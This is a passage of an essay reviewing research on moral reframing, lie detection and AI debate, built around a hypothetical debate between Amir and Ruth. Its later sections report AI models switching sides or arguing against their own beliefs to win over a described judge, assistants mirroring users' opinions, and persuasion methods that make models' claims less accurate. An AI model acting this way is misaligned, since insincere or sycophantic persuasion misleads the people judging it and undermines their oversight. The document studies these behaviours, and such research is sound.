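People rarely argue from the listener's own premises unless someone suggests it. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) discusses two 2015 studies by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. In the first, 93 liberals wrote a few sentences to convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and could win $50 if their arguments worked. Only 8 appealed to the conservative values of loyalty, authority or purity, while 69 appealed to the liberal values of care or fairness. Thirty-two attacked a conservative value, for instance by telling religious readers that their faith should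 have no part in the law. In the second study, 84 conservatives wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language of the United States, and 7 appealed to a liberal value.

Feinberg and Willer tested whether the writers hadn't thought of using the other side's values or had thought of it and disliked the idea. They showed new participants two finished arguments and asked which would persuade opponents better. Most picked the reframed one (64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives). Of those who picked it, 20% of the liberals and 6% of the conservatives said they still would not send it.

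Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to imagine running a workshop on the environment for conservative neighbours. They could open with a message about care for poor communities or one about patriotism and purity, and 73% chose the second. Most of those who chose it expected it to work, while those who refused wanted to stay true to their own values.

The participants' comments show that people can choose the same message with very different attitudes. One who chose the patriotic message wrote that not being conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either". Another chose it out of contempt because, in their view, conservatives don't care about the poor. A conservative reading the message could not have told which of the two had sent it. A third participant turned it down because "it felt too disingenuous", though they thought it might work better in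 some places. Those who chose the patriotic message rated feelings such as sincerity slightly lower for it (3.09 out of 5) than for the message they passed over (3.27).

### Reading one

Feinberg and Willer then tested reframed arguments on readers. In each of four experiments, participants read a short article and rated their support for a policy on a five-point scale. The table shows the differences for readers whose politics would usually lead them to oppose the policy.

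| Policy and readers | Reframed argument | What the comparison group read | Difference in support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, conservatives | Uninsured people spread disease | Health care is a right | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| Military spending, liberals | The military helps poor people reach equal standing | The military unites the nation | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | Same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | All citizens deserve equal treatment | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
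| Official English, liberals | Immigrants who learn English face less discrimination | A history of neckties | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

The experiments had 258 to 306 participants each, which is why the intervals are so wide. The health-care result is the weakest. The same readers' support for universal health care in general rose by only 0.26, and that interval includes zero.

The "conservative" reader in the health-care experiment is also only slightly right of centre. The researchers estimated each effect for a reader one standard deviation from the sample's average politics, which puts this reader at about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. The result is therefore much better evidence about such readers than about committed opponents of the Act.

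The marriage experiment is evidence that reframing does more than avoid the annoyance the usual argument might cause, because it included a group who read about the history of skiing instead. Conservatives who read the patriotic argument supported same-sex marriage more than the skiing group by 0.52, while those who read the fairness argument did not differ detectably from the skiing group. In the experiment on official English, the argument from fairness changed the views of readers who ranked fairness high among their values and had no detectable effect on those who ranked it low, as we would expect if the effect depended on the readers' own values.

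The researchers wrote these articles themselves, using a dictionary of moral words. When they tested the few reframed arguments that participants had written, those by conservatives persuaded liberals better than ordinary arguments did, but those by liberals made no difference to conservatives. Nobody argued back in any of the experiments, and the researchers didn't check whether the effects lasted.

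### Candidates, and failures to replicate

The method can also weaken people's support for a candidate they favor. Before the 2016 American presidential election, Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, showed conservatives messages opposing Donald Trump. Those who read that he had been disloyal supported him less than those who read a criticism based on a more liberal value. A second study did the same with liberals and Hillary Clinton, using a criticism based on fairness. The 2016 preprint reports samples of 397 and 392. Arguing this way is close to internal critique, since the reader can keep her own standard and conclude that her candidate falls short of it.

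Later tests have been less favorable, especially on the environment. Wolsko and colleagues (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, tested whether appeals to conservative values would win conservatives over to conservation. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated this work in two preregistered studies. Such appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in either study.

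*Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) tested separate messages for loyalty, authority and purity on 705 American adults and found no effect. *Green and Good*, a preregistered 2025 experiment with 715 adults, compared five moral framings of climate change. Matching the framing to readers' values did not increase their support for climate policy, but a mismatch made them rate the message as less effective.

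Feinberg and Willer have suggested that some failures come from badly constructed messages, which stir the wrong emotions or sound wrong to the audience. This may well be true, but it could be used to explain away any failure unless researchers say in advance what a well-constructed message looks like. The failures are mostly on environmental topics, so they don't directly overturn the results on marriage or military spending. But they make it risky to assume that an argument will work on a new topic because its values match the audience's.

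*Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (University of Groningen, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Sylvia Xu and colleagues, who pooled experiments on moral appeals in general. The meta-analysis doesn't settle the matter either, because most moral appeals don't try to use values that the speaker lacks. An average over all of them doesn't show whether Amir should argue from desert or from jobs and homes.

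### Guessing a listener's values and asking for them

In most of these experiments, the researchers inferred readers' values from their politics. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in three experiments with 3,455 people. Care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Climate messages that appealed to people's actual top value modestly increased their concern about the climate and their support for climate policy, whatever their politics. Messages based on the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

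This could explain some of the failures above. If a researcher sends conservatives a message about purity because they are supposed to value it, many of them will get an argument from a value they care about less than compassion. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* (2025) fits this explanation. Arguments from care and fairness also moved right-leaning participants, and the effect did not fade over the eight weeks, though the researchers relied on self-reported behaviour.

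*Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, by Kalla, Levine and Broockman, reports the experiment most like a conversation between Amir and Ruth. Canvassers talked to people on their doorsteps about abortion and fitted their arguments to the moral values each person expressed. According to Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, these conversations made people more favourable to abortion rights. The canvassers started from something the listener had said, as an argument ex concessis should. But they also listened and paid attention, so a comparison with people who had no such conversation can't show how much fitting the arguments to the listener's values contributed.

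Reinero and colleagues' result gives Amir a practical reason to ask Ruth what she thinks before he argues from her views. If he assumes from her party that she believes offenders deserve harsh punishment, when she cares most about shopkeepers' safety, he may make her less willing to support work orders.

### What happens to the values afterwards

Persuading a listener through one of her values may make her hold that value more firmly, a possibility Feinberg and Willer raised themselves. For example, a liberal who wins support for same-sex marriage by appealing to loyalty may make loyalty more respectable as a reason for policies he opposes.

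In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal and colleagues ran experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, using messages that opposed new uses of data, such as crime surveillance and software that screens job applicants. Both moral and non-moral arguments persuaded people. The moral arguments also made people see the issue as more of a moral one, which can make them less willing to compromise, while the non-moral arguments made them see it as less of a moral issue.

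So Amir could win Ruth's vote with D and then find it harder to bargain with her over how many hours of work an offender should do. This is a drawback even if D was a fair premise to use. It also suggests that he shouldn't give up too quickly on reasons like jobs and homes, since a practical argument that works may leave her more flexible.

### When the audience doubts the speaker

No speaker in the experiments described so far told the audience that he rejected the value he was arguing from, so the experiments can't show whether Amir would lose Ruth's vote by making the kind of disclosure Rawls required. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla say that researchers have largely ignored factors other than the message itself, such as who delivers it. They suspect that a speaker may have to acknowledge the audience's values sincerely, or even share them, to be credible.

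In *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2023), conservatives and moderates read about Scott Miller, an invented Democratic presidential candidate with progressive economic policies. They supported him more when he defended those policies in terms of patriotism, family and tradition. But participants who read this version also read that his own principles were loyalty and respect for tradition. They may have supported him because they believed he shared their values, and someone who said he didn't might have done worse.

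Other experiments varied who was speaking. Kristin Hurst and Marc Stern tested messages about moving away from fossil fuels, according to Ohio State University. Of the conservatives who read a conservative message from a conservative organisation, 49% said it made them more likely to support the change, against 29% of those who read a liberal message from a liberal organisation. These groups differed in both message and source, so the 20-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of either. Overall, the conservative message worked better on conservatives than the liberal one, and its advantage was largest when it came from a conservative source. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, similarly found that a climate appeal could have more impact when it came from Republican leaders.

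These results give some support to Clayton and Stevens's advice to leave an argument to someone who shares the listener's outlook. They don't show that an honest outsider does badly. Readers can tell from an organisation's name which side it is on, and they may guess at its motives. Amir would tell Ruth his motives himself, which could make her trust him more or less than she would trust a stranger from the other side.

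Research on hypocrisy is less direct evidence, but it gives some idea of the risk. Tamar Kreps and colleagues ran 15 online experiments in which more than 5,500 Americans read about leaders who had changed their minds. According to Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*, participants thought leaders who had abandoned a moral position were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had abandoned a practical one. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that leaders who explained the change by describing a personally transformative experience still looked hypocritical, but no longer looked less effective or less deserving of support.

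Kreps warned that leaders who take up an inauthentic moral view to please an audience could suffer for it later. This is a reasonable extrapolation from her experiments, which tested changes of mind. It applies best if Amir argues from desert as if he believed in it and Ruth later hears him tell a colleague that desert is nonsense. If he had told her at the start that he rejects desert, he would have no professed belief to go back on, though she might still find it odd that he argues from it. We don't know how these two effects compare, but researchers could test this cheaply by adding a sentence to half the copies of a reframed message, disclosing that the speaker doesn't hold its premise.

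### When an AI system does the tailoring

AI systems can easily tailor an argument to each reader, so researchers have asked how much more persuasive tailoring makes it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some human and AI opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this profile, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were about 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no profile. Without the profile, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people were.

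The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't measure how much the profile added to GPT-4's persuasiveness. It's also an increase in odds, not the share of participants who changed their minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) report a far larger set of experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalization added less than one percentage point to persuasion on average. Further training for persuasiveness and instructions on how to argue had much larger effects, and models were especially persuasive when they made many factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

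That loss of accuracy is serious, but it came with the stronger methods, so it doesn't show that a model makes more false claims when it is given a profile of the listener. A model could tailor an argument by choosing, from several true reasons, the one most relevant to the listener, or by inventing a fact she would like to hear. We would have to check its claims with and without the profile to know which it was doing.

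In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI system differs from a canvasser in many ways, including how quickly it can produce relevant facts, so its advantage over people doesn't measure the effect of tailoring.

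Salvi's GPT-4 also had less direct information about its readers' beliefs than Amir has about Ruth's. A model told that its reader is a 60-year-old Republican has to infer what she believes, much as Amir would if he inferred T from Ruth's party. A debater given Ruth's statement that soft penalties invite theft would not have to infer that belief. In research on tailored messages generally, matching people's motives has been associated with larger effects than matching traits such as demographics, although this comparison is between separate studies. The small average effect of personalization is therefore weak reassurance about a debater that has been given its judge's stated premises. Experiments with AI debaters and judges who hold prior beliefs test something closer to that case.

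### What a change in agreement can tell us

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether people agree more with a conclusion after reading an argument for it. An increase in agreement alone doesn't show whether readers were manipulated or saw a good reason to agree.

The military-spending experiment shows why. Liberals who read the fairness article also came to rate the military 0.63 points higher, on a five-point scale, as an institution that reduces inequality. A statistical analysis suggested that this accounted for their greater support for spending. If so, they reasoned much as Ruth would in accepting the argument from D. They already valued fairness, accepted a new claim about what serves it, and drew the conclusion. That's a sensible way to change one's mind if the new claim is well supported, but the same steps would increase support just as much if the claim were false.

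Even that much is uncertain, because the researchers measured both attitudes after people had read the article. Some readers may have become more supportive of military spending first, then justified their support by crediting the military with reducing inequality.

We should be equally careful in judging people who aren't persuaded. A conservative who reads that protecting nature is patriotic and doesn't change her view may be stubborn, or she may have noticed that patriotism, as the message describes it, gives her little reason to prefer one energy policy to another.

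A better experiment would measure something besides agreement. *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans’ belief* reports a preregistered experiment that did this with 2,009 conservative Republicans. The researchers presented accuracy as a conservative value, tied to patriotism and respect for tradition. Participants said they valued accuracy more after reading the message, but it had no significant direct effect on how accurately they rated true and false headlines. If the researchers had asked only about values, they would have counted the message as a success.

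For an argument like Amir's, researchers could give every reader the same appeal to desert and vary the support for the other premise, that supervised work repays what a thief owes. One group would get good evidence that offenders on work orders make up the shops' losses, and another would get evidence with an obvious flaw. If both groups moved equally far towards supporting work orders, the quality of the evidence would not explain the change. The researchers could then tell the first group that the evidence had been withdrawn and ask for their views again. Readers who had relied on it should become less sure of work orders, unless they had another reason to support them.

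## What a judge can and cannot tell from an argument

A judge has only the argument in front of her, and can't withdraw a piece of evidence to see which readers change their minds, as an experimenter can. When Ruth hears the case for work orders argued from T, she can ask whether the speaker believes T, whether T is true, and whether her verdict depends on T. If she worries that someone is exploiting her, she will probably start with what the speaker believes, which is the hardest of these to find out. She can check whether T is true by looking up evidence on deterrence, and whether her verdict depends on T just by examining her own reasons.

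### Two speakers, the same words

The four versions of Amir gave Ruth the same argument in the same words, though only one of them believed T, so reading more closely would not help her tell them apart. An argument can be evidence of its author's beliefs only if sincere and insincere people tend to write differently, which researchers can test.

Sometimes a transcript contains more than the argument. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is about statements that a language model makes while believing them false. It calls such a falsehood "contextual" if the transcript alone establishes it, and "introspective" if it depends on what the model believes for some other reason, such as its training. Suppose an AI debater asserts T even though its notes include a study showing that harsher penalties don't deter shoplifters. Anyone who reads the notes and the argument can see the conflict. If the debater knew about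 deterrence only from its training, Ruth would see nothing wrong.

These categories cover only what a model asserts. A debater that writes "you hold that harsher penalties deter, and work orders are harsher" hasn't asserted T, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss its use of T.

### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who could hear the speaker, so Ruth would not lose much by reading a debate instead of watching it.

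In studies with equal numbers of lies and truths, a judge who called a statement a lie was right about 56% of the time. So if Ruth starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Amir is insincere, a feeling that he is lying should raise that only to about 56%. She may do worse with a prepared argument, since judges in these experiments found planned statements harder to assess than unplanned ones.

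Later work also gives little support for using cues to detect lies. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* describes simulations in which, assuming a slight bias towards publishing significant results, the evidence on cues to lying matched what we would expect if people could not use them to spot lies at all. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, doubts that cues can show whether a particular statement is honest.

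There is some evidence on the other side. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people relied only on the best available cue, such as how detailed a story was, and were right 59% to 79% of the time. But T isn't a story about something that happened to Amir, so Ruth can't look for the details of a real memory. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* notes that researchers have studied verbal cues mainly in accounts of people's own experiences, not in reported opinions or attitudes.

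Ruth may also rely on the wrong cues. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, so a nervous councillor who believes T could seem less honest to her than a polished salesman who doesn't. An AI debater is likely to sound competent whichever side it argues.

### Whether software does better

Computer programs that classify statements as honest or deceptive have higher reported accuracy than people. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 such programs and estimated their accuracy at 74.4%, where chance is again 50%. Newer methods, including large language models, had not raised it.

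That figure probably overstates what Ruth could expect. Only about 12% of the reports in the review used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and programs did worse on a dataset they hadn't been trained on. The most common task was detecting fake reviews, which may have little in common with arguments about shoplifting.

General-purpose language models also tend to judge messages true too readily. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that people judged 59% to 64% of messages to be true, while AI models judged 67% to 99% true, depending on the prompt. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its highest accuracy at detecting deception was 57.7%, when people were describing their feelings about friends. Both papers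 tested older models, so newer ones may do better.

The evidence closest to Ruth's situation comes from Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* They asked people to argue in writing for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its author didn't believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. In two of the three collections of texts, participants reported their beliefs before and after writing, in case arguing for the statement had changed their minds.

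The usual linguistic signs of lying had almost no relation to whether the writers believed what they argued. Several kinds of software, including large language models, performed near chance on these texts, although some had done well on older collections. Velutharambath and colleagues think those earlier successes came largely from quirks in how the older texts were gathered. The language models, including the larger ones, labelled most arguments honest. Their explanations often relied on factual accuracy or the presence of personal opinions as a sign of honesty.

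Amir's case might be even harder, because the insincere writers in this study defended a conclusion they rejected, while Amir believes his conclusion, rejects only a premise, and is sincere in most of what he tells Ruth about work orders.

### Signs that a speaker rejects the premise

Ruth can still look for more specific signs. One is that the speaker says "you hold that harsher penalties deter", where someone who believed T might simply say "harsher penalties deter". Lie-detection researchers have a related idea called distancing, which is that liars refer to themselves less and to other people more. But people can confidently assert things they don't believe. In a pair of opinions on abortion that Loconte and colleagues print, the sincere writer admits to being torn and says "I believe", while the insincere one flatly says that abortion should not be allowed.

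An honest speaker would also say "you hold", to avoid passing off T as his own view. The phrase gives Ruth some reason to think that he doesn't share T, but it is no evidence that he is trying to deceive her. She should be more concerned about a speaker who rejects T and takes care to hide that he does.

A speaker may also avoid stating T. *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that liars in interviews commonly keep their stories simple and withhold information that could expose them. But someone who believes T could also leave it out, since Ruth already accepts it. She learns more from the speaker's silence if an opponent has challenged T and he still won't defend it.

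Ruth may learn more by comparing what Amir tells different people. If he tells her that work orders are harsher than jail and tells another councillor that they are milder, he probably doesn't believe both. She should still ask him, because he could mean that work orders take up more of an offender's weekends but restrict his liberty less. Talking to her about what offenders deserve and to someone else about jobs would not be suspicious, because he could consistently accept both reasons. The organisers of an AI debate could make the same comparison by describing different judges to the same debater.

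The most direct test is for Ruth to ask Amir, "Do you assert T yourself?" If he says no, she knows he isn't asserting it. If he says yes, he has committed himself to T, and he has lied if he doesn't believe it. She can then ask for his reasons.

*All mouth and trousers?* (Mann, Vrij and colleagues, 2023) gives some support for that follow-up. The researchers interviewed 110 people about which protests were acceptable, after telling half of them to claim they would accept only much milder action than they really would. Over three questions about their stated views, the sincere participants gave about three supporting reasons and the others gave about one. Raters who didn't know who was lying also found the sincere answers more plausible, by 4.4 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale.

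The interviewers also asked participants to argue against the view they had stated. Sincere people should find this harder than defending their view, but liars should not, because their real reasons oppose the stated view. Earlier experiments had found such a pattern, but this one did not. The sincere participants sounded more plausible on this question too, and Mann and colleagues suspect that they had oversimplified the question.

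An AI debater is less likely to run out of reasons. Carro and colleagues found that another AI model rated debaters' arguments clearer and more relevant when the debaters argued against their own measured beliefs. A judge who took good reasons as a sign of sincerity could therefore trust a debater that doesn't believe what it is arguing.

A model's answer to a direct question may also depend on who is asking. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 AI assistants, first by repeatedly asking for their opinions and then by drawing them into an argument. The assistants mirrored the user at a median rate of 50% under direct questioning and 79% in the argument. A debater that tells Ruth it believes T may only be agreeing with her.

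### What an evasive answer is worth

Suppose Ruth asks whether the speaker believes T and he changes the subject. How much this should worry her depends on how often sincere speakers do the same. Imagine 60% of speakers who reject T evade the question and 20% of those who believe it do. Of 100 speakers of each kind, 60 insincere and 20 sincere ones would evade it, so 60 of the 80 evasive speakers would be insincere. If Ruth initially thought there was a 50% chance that the speaker was insincere, she should now think there is a 75% chance.

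If she started with a suspicion of only 10%, the same evasion should raise it to 25%. The speaker would still more likely be sincere than not, so she would be wrong to treat the evasion as proof.

Evasive answers can also stop being a sign of insincerity. If developers train an AI debater to win verdicts, and judges mark it down for evasive answers, it will tend to learn to give direct ones. Suppose training reduces the rate of evasion among insincere debaters from 60% to 20%, the same as among sincere ones. An evasive answer would then leave Ruth's suspicion at 50%. If the rate among insincere debaters fell to 10%, evasion would become a sign of sincerity, and a judge who relied on the old rates would draw the wrong conclusion.

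To know the current rates, someone has to find out what debaters believe without relying on their arguments. Carro and colleagues asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. They admit this is a fairly weak measure, since it shows only that a model answers consistently. But debate organisers can still compare these answers with what the debater tells the judge.

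### Testing whether the verdict depends on T

Ruth can apply the dependence test without knowing anything about the speaker. She asks how likely it is that work orders are the better policy (Q) if T is true, and how likely it is if T is false. Suppose her answers are 0.8 and 0.3, and she gives T a probability of 0.9. Her overall probability for Q is then:

Pr(Q) = (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.75

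If she votes for whichever policy she thinks is more likely to be better, she votes for work orders. She would be undecided if she gave T a probability of 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Below that, she should vote for jail. Her verdict depends on how probable she thinks T is, so she should check T before she votes.

The result would be different if she had other good reasons for work orders. Suppose she accepted Amir's point about jobs and homes, and so would still give Q a probability of 0.6 if T were false.

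| Probability of T | Probability of Q if she relies mainly on T | Probability of Q if she has other good reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

At 0.9, the two cases look almost the same, so Ruth can't tell from her confidence in the verdict how much she relies on T. To find out, she has to imagine that T is false. If she has the other reasons, she would vote for work orders whatever she learned about deterrence, and could leave T unchecked.

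Ruth may still underestimate how useful it would be to check T. When she relies mainly on T, she has a 75% chance of choosing the better policy by her own figures. Finding out for certain whether T is true would raise that only to 79%, because she already gives T a probability of 0.9. A councillor who gave T a probability of 0.5 would go from 55% to 75%. Ruth's gain is small because of the same 0.9 that the check would test, so if she has never looked at the evidence on deterrence, she shouldn't use her confidence in T as a reason not to look.

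Ruth should drop T and D together as well as one at a time, because her verdict might survive the loss of either one but not of both. She can't test a premise she hasn't noticed, such as the old man's belief that cold causes flu, which his nurse relied on without mentioning. Some debate rules are meant to bring such premises into the open.

### Why the speaker's belief can still matter

Even if Ruth can check T for herself, Amir's opinion of it can be useful to her, because checking takes time and Amir may know more than she does. If he does, his disbelief is evidence against T.

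Suppose that people who have studied shoplifting as he has are right about T 80% of the time, whether T is true or false. Ruth gives T a probability of 0.9 before she learns that he rejects it. At that probability, T would be true in 90 out of 100 cases, and he would wrongly reject it in 18 of those. T would be false in the other 10, and he would rightly reject it in 8. So T would be true in 18 of the 26 cases in which he rejects it, and she should lower her probability for T to about 0.69. If she relies mainly on T, this reduces her probability for Q from 0.75 to about 0.65.

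She would still vote for work orders. But if a second person, equally well informed and with separate evidence, also rejected T, she should lower her probability for T to 0.36 and vote for jail. If Amir's judgment about deterrence were no more accurate than a coin toss, his disbelief should not change her view of T.

Ruth would learn much less from an evasive answer than from an admission. With the same figures, and the original evasion rates of 60% and 20%, an evasive answer from Amir should lower her probability for T only from 0.9 to about 0.83. Evasion is weak evidence of what he believes, and his belief is imperfect evidence about deterrence. She would usually learn more by asking him what he knows about shoplifters than by studying how he answers.

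An AI debater may know far more than its judge, so its belief could be valuable evidence. But the judge cannot infer that belief from the debater's assigned side or its use of T. The same model's answers about deterrence when nobody has asked it to win would be better evidence of what it believes, if the organisers let her see them.

### When the premise is a value

Ruth can't use theft records to check D, the claim that offenders should get what they deserve. Carro and colleagues' debates were about questions of this kind, which have no known right answer. Even if there are moral facts, as some philosophers think, Ruth has no agreed way to find out whether she or Amir is the better judge of them. His rejection of D therefore gives her a weaker reason to change her mind than his rejection of T would if he had studied deterrence.

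She can still check any factual belief behind D, such as the belief that punishment helps victims recover. She can also apply the dependence test to a value by asking how much weight she gives it, rather than how likely it is to be true, and whether she would vote differently if she gave it less. If she would choose work orders only when desert matters more to her than safety, her verdict depends on that ranking. She can't learn from Amir's opinion of desert whether the ranking is right, but his objections may help her decide whether she still accepts it.

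## Experiments with AI debaters and judges who hold prior beliefs

In a debate, Ruth doesn't have to test T on her own, because the rival debater can attack it. This helps only if a judge who starts with a false belief gives it up when a debater explains what is wrong with it. It may help less if the debaters know her beliefs and can plan their arguments around them. Researchers have studied these two situations in separate experiments.

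### Debaters who know the judge's views

In 2025, Carro and colleagues measured the beliefs of four AI models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) on 145 moral and opinion questions. Before each debate, they gave the model a description of the person who would supposedly judge it, written so that the judge would probably disagree with the model. One model, for example, put doing one's duty above retribution, so its judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The model read the question and the description, then chose which side to defend.

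The models often chose the side they didn't believe, but much less often when they had no description of the judge. Claude and Gemini did this more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models did it more often in debate.

A model that switched sides gave up its own conclusion to suit the judge, whereas Amir supports work orders throughout and borrows Ruth's premise, T, to argue for them. The instructions also encouraged switching by telling the model that its goal was to convince the judge. These models would use what they knew about a judge to decide what to argue, but we don't learn whether they would pick out one of the judge's false beliefs and build a case on it.

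The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, as the judge. Each side spoke three times. In the main format, both sides wrote at the same time, and every model argued both sides of each question against every other model. Carro and colleagues gave the debaters chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten times for every loss. o3 was rated 199 points above Gemini, so it should have won about 76% of their debates, and it actually won 80%.

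Each model also received separate ratings for arguing for and against its own beliefs, and all four did better when arguing for them. If that holds generally, it is good news for debate, because a debater that disbelieves its own side would start at a disadvantage.

But the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. Many of the questions have an answer most people would accept, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have. Haiku judged each question 24 times in the main format, with different debaters and with the arguments in both orders, and on average it chose the same side 84.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial part. If those beliefs usually matched the debaters', a debater would win more often by arguing for what it believed, even if sincerity did not make it argue any better.

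The ratings of individual arguments fit this explanation. GPT-5-chat, which wasn't told which side each debater believed, rated arguments against the debaters' beliefs as clearer and more relevant, and tended to rate them as better supported by evidence. If Haiku based its verdicts on those qualities, we would expect debaters to have won more often when arguing against their beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so may produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds for AI. It's also possible that the less popular side of a question needs a more careful defence.

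The experiment has other limits. Haiku did not play the judge described to the debaters and was instructed to be objective. A debater could therefore prepare a case for a vindictive judge and then face one who wasn't, so the results don't show whether tailoring an argument to a judge's real beliefs would have won more debates. No humans judged the debates. The questions had no agreed answers, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the verdicts were correct.

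### People who start with a false belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions with correct answers. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. Each topic also had a true and a false general belief. For supersonic aircraft, the false general belief is that nobody has built one that works reliably. In one pair on this topic, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for early research and then gave up.

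Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short rounds. The debater on the false side had to argue from the false general belief, and its opponent from the true one. In the aircraft debate, the false side argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." For a judge who thought supersonic aircraft had never worked, this was an argument from her own premise. The debater didn't know she held it, because the researchers didn't tell the debaters what the judges believed.

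The study used 507 human responses across five versions of the experiment. Each person first said which general belief they held, then chose between the two statements, and chose again at the end. Of the 92 people who read a debate alone, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

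| What the judge saw | General belief at the start | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |

After debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. Most of the improvement came from people with the false general belief, 13 of whom switched to the right answer while 2 switched away. This result matters most for Ruth, but it is not statistically significant on its own after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even after debate, judges with the false belief did worse than chance, because the false statements were written to appeal to them.

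Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. It raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. The difference in accuracy is less clear than it looks, because the consultancy group happened to start ten points higher and so the two groups finished only nine points apart.

If a debate convinced Ruth that T was false, she should also reconsider her other opinions that depend on T. Carro and colleagues tested something similar by asking 89 people, after the debate, about a different pair of statements on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, because this figure is close to the 57.6% for people asked about the pair they had just seen debated. But true accuracy on a different pair could plausibly be anywhere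 from 13 points lower to 15 points higher than on the debated pair, so the correction might carry over completely or not at all.

The topics were deliberately unfamiliar, and most people probably had no strong feelings about them. Ruth, who has said publicly that soft penalties invite theft, would find it harder to change her mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) came closer to her situation by using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, human judges gained less from debate in that study, though they also started out more accurate and so had less room to improve. In the 2026 experiment, people who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than confident people, but this difference could also be due to chance.

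### AI models told to hold a false belief

The AI judges could choose the right statement most of the time before they read a debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so about 85% of the time. To create judges with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues therefore wrote a general belief, either true or false, into the judge's instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate.

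| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
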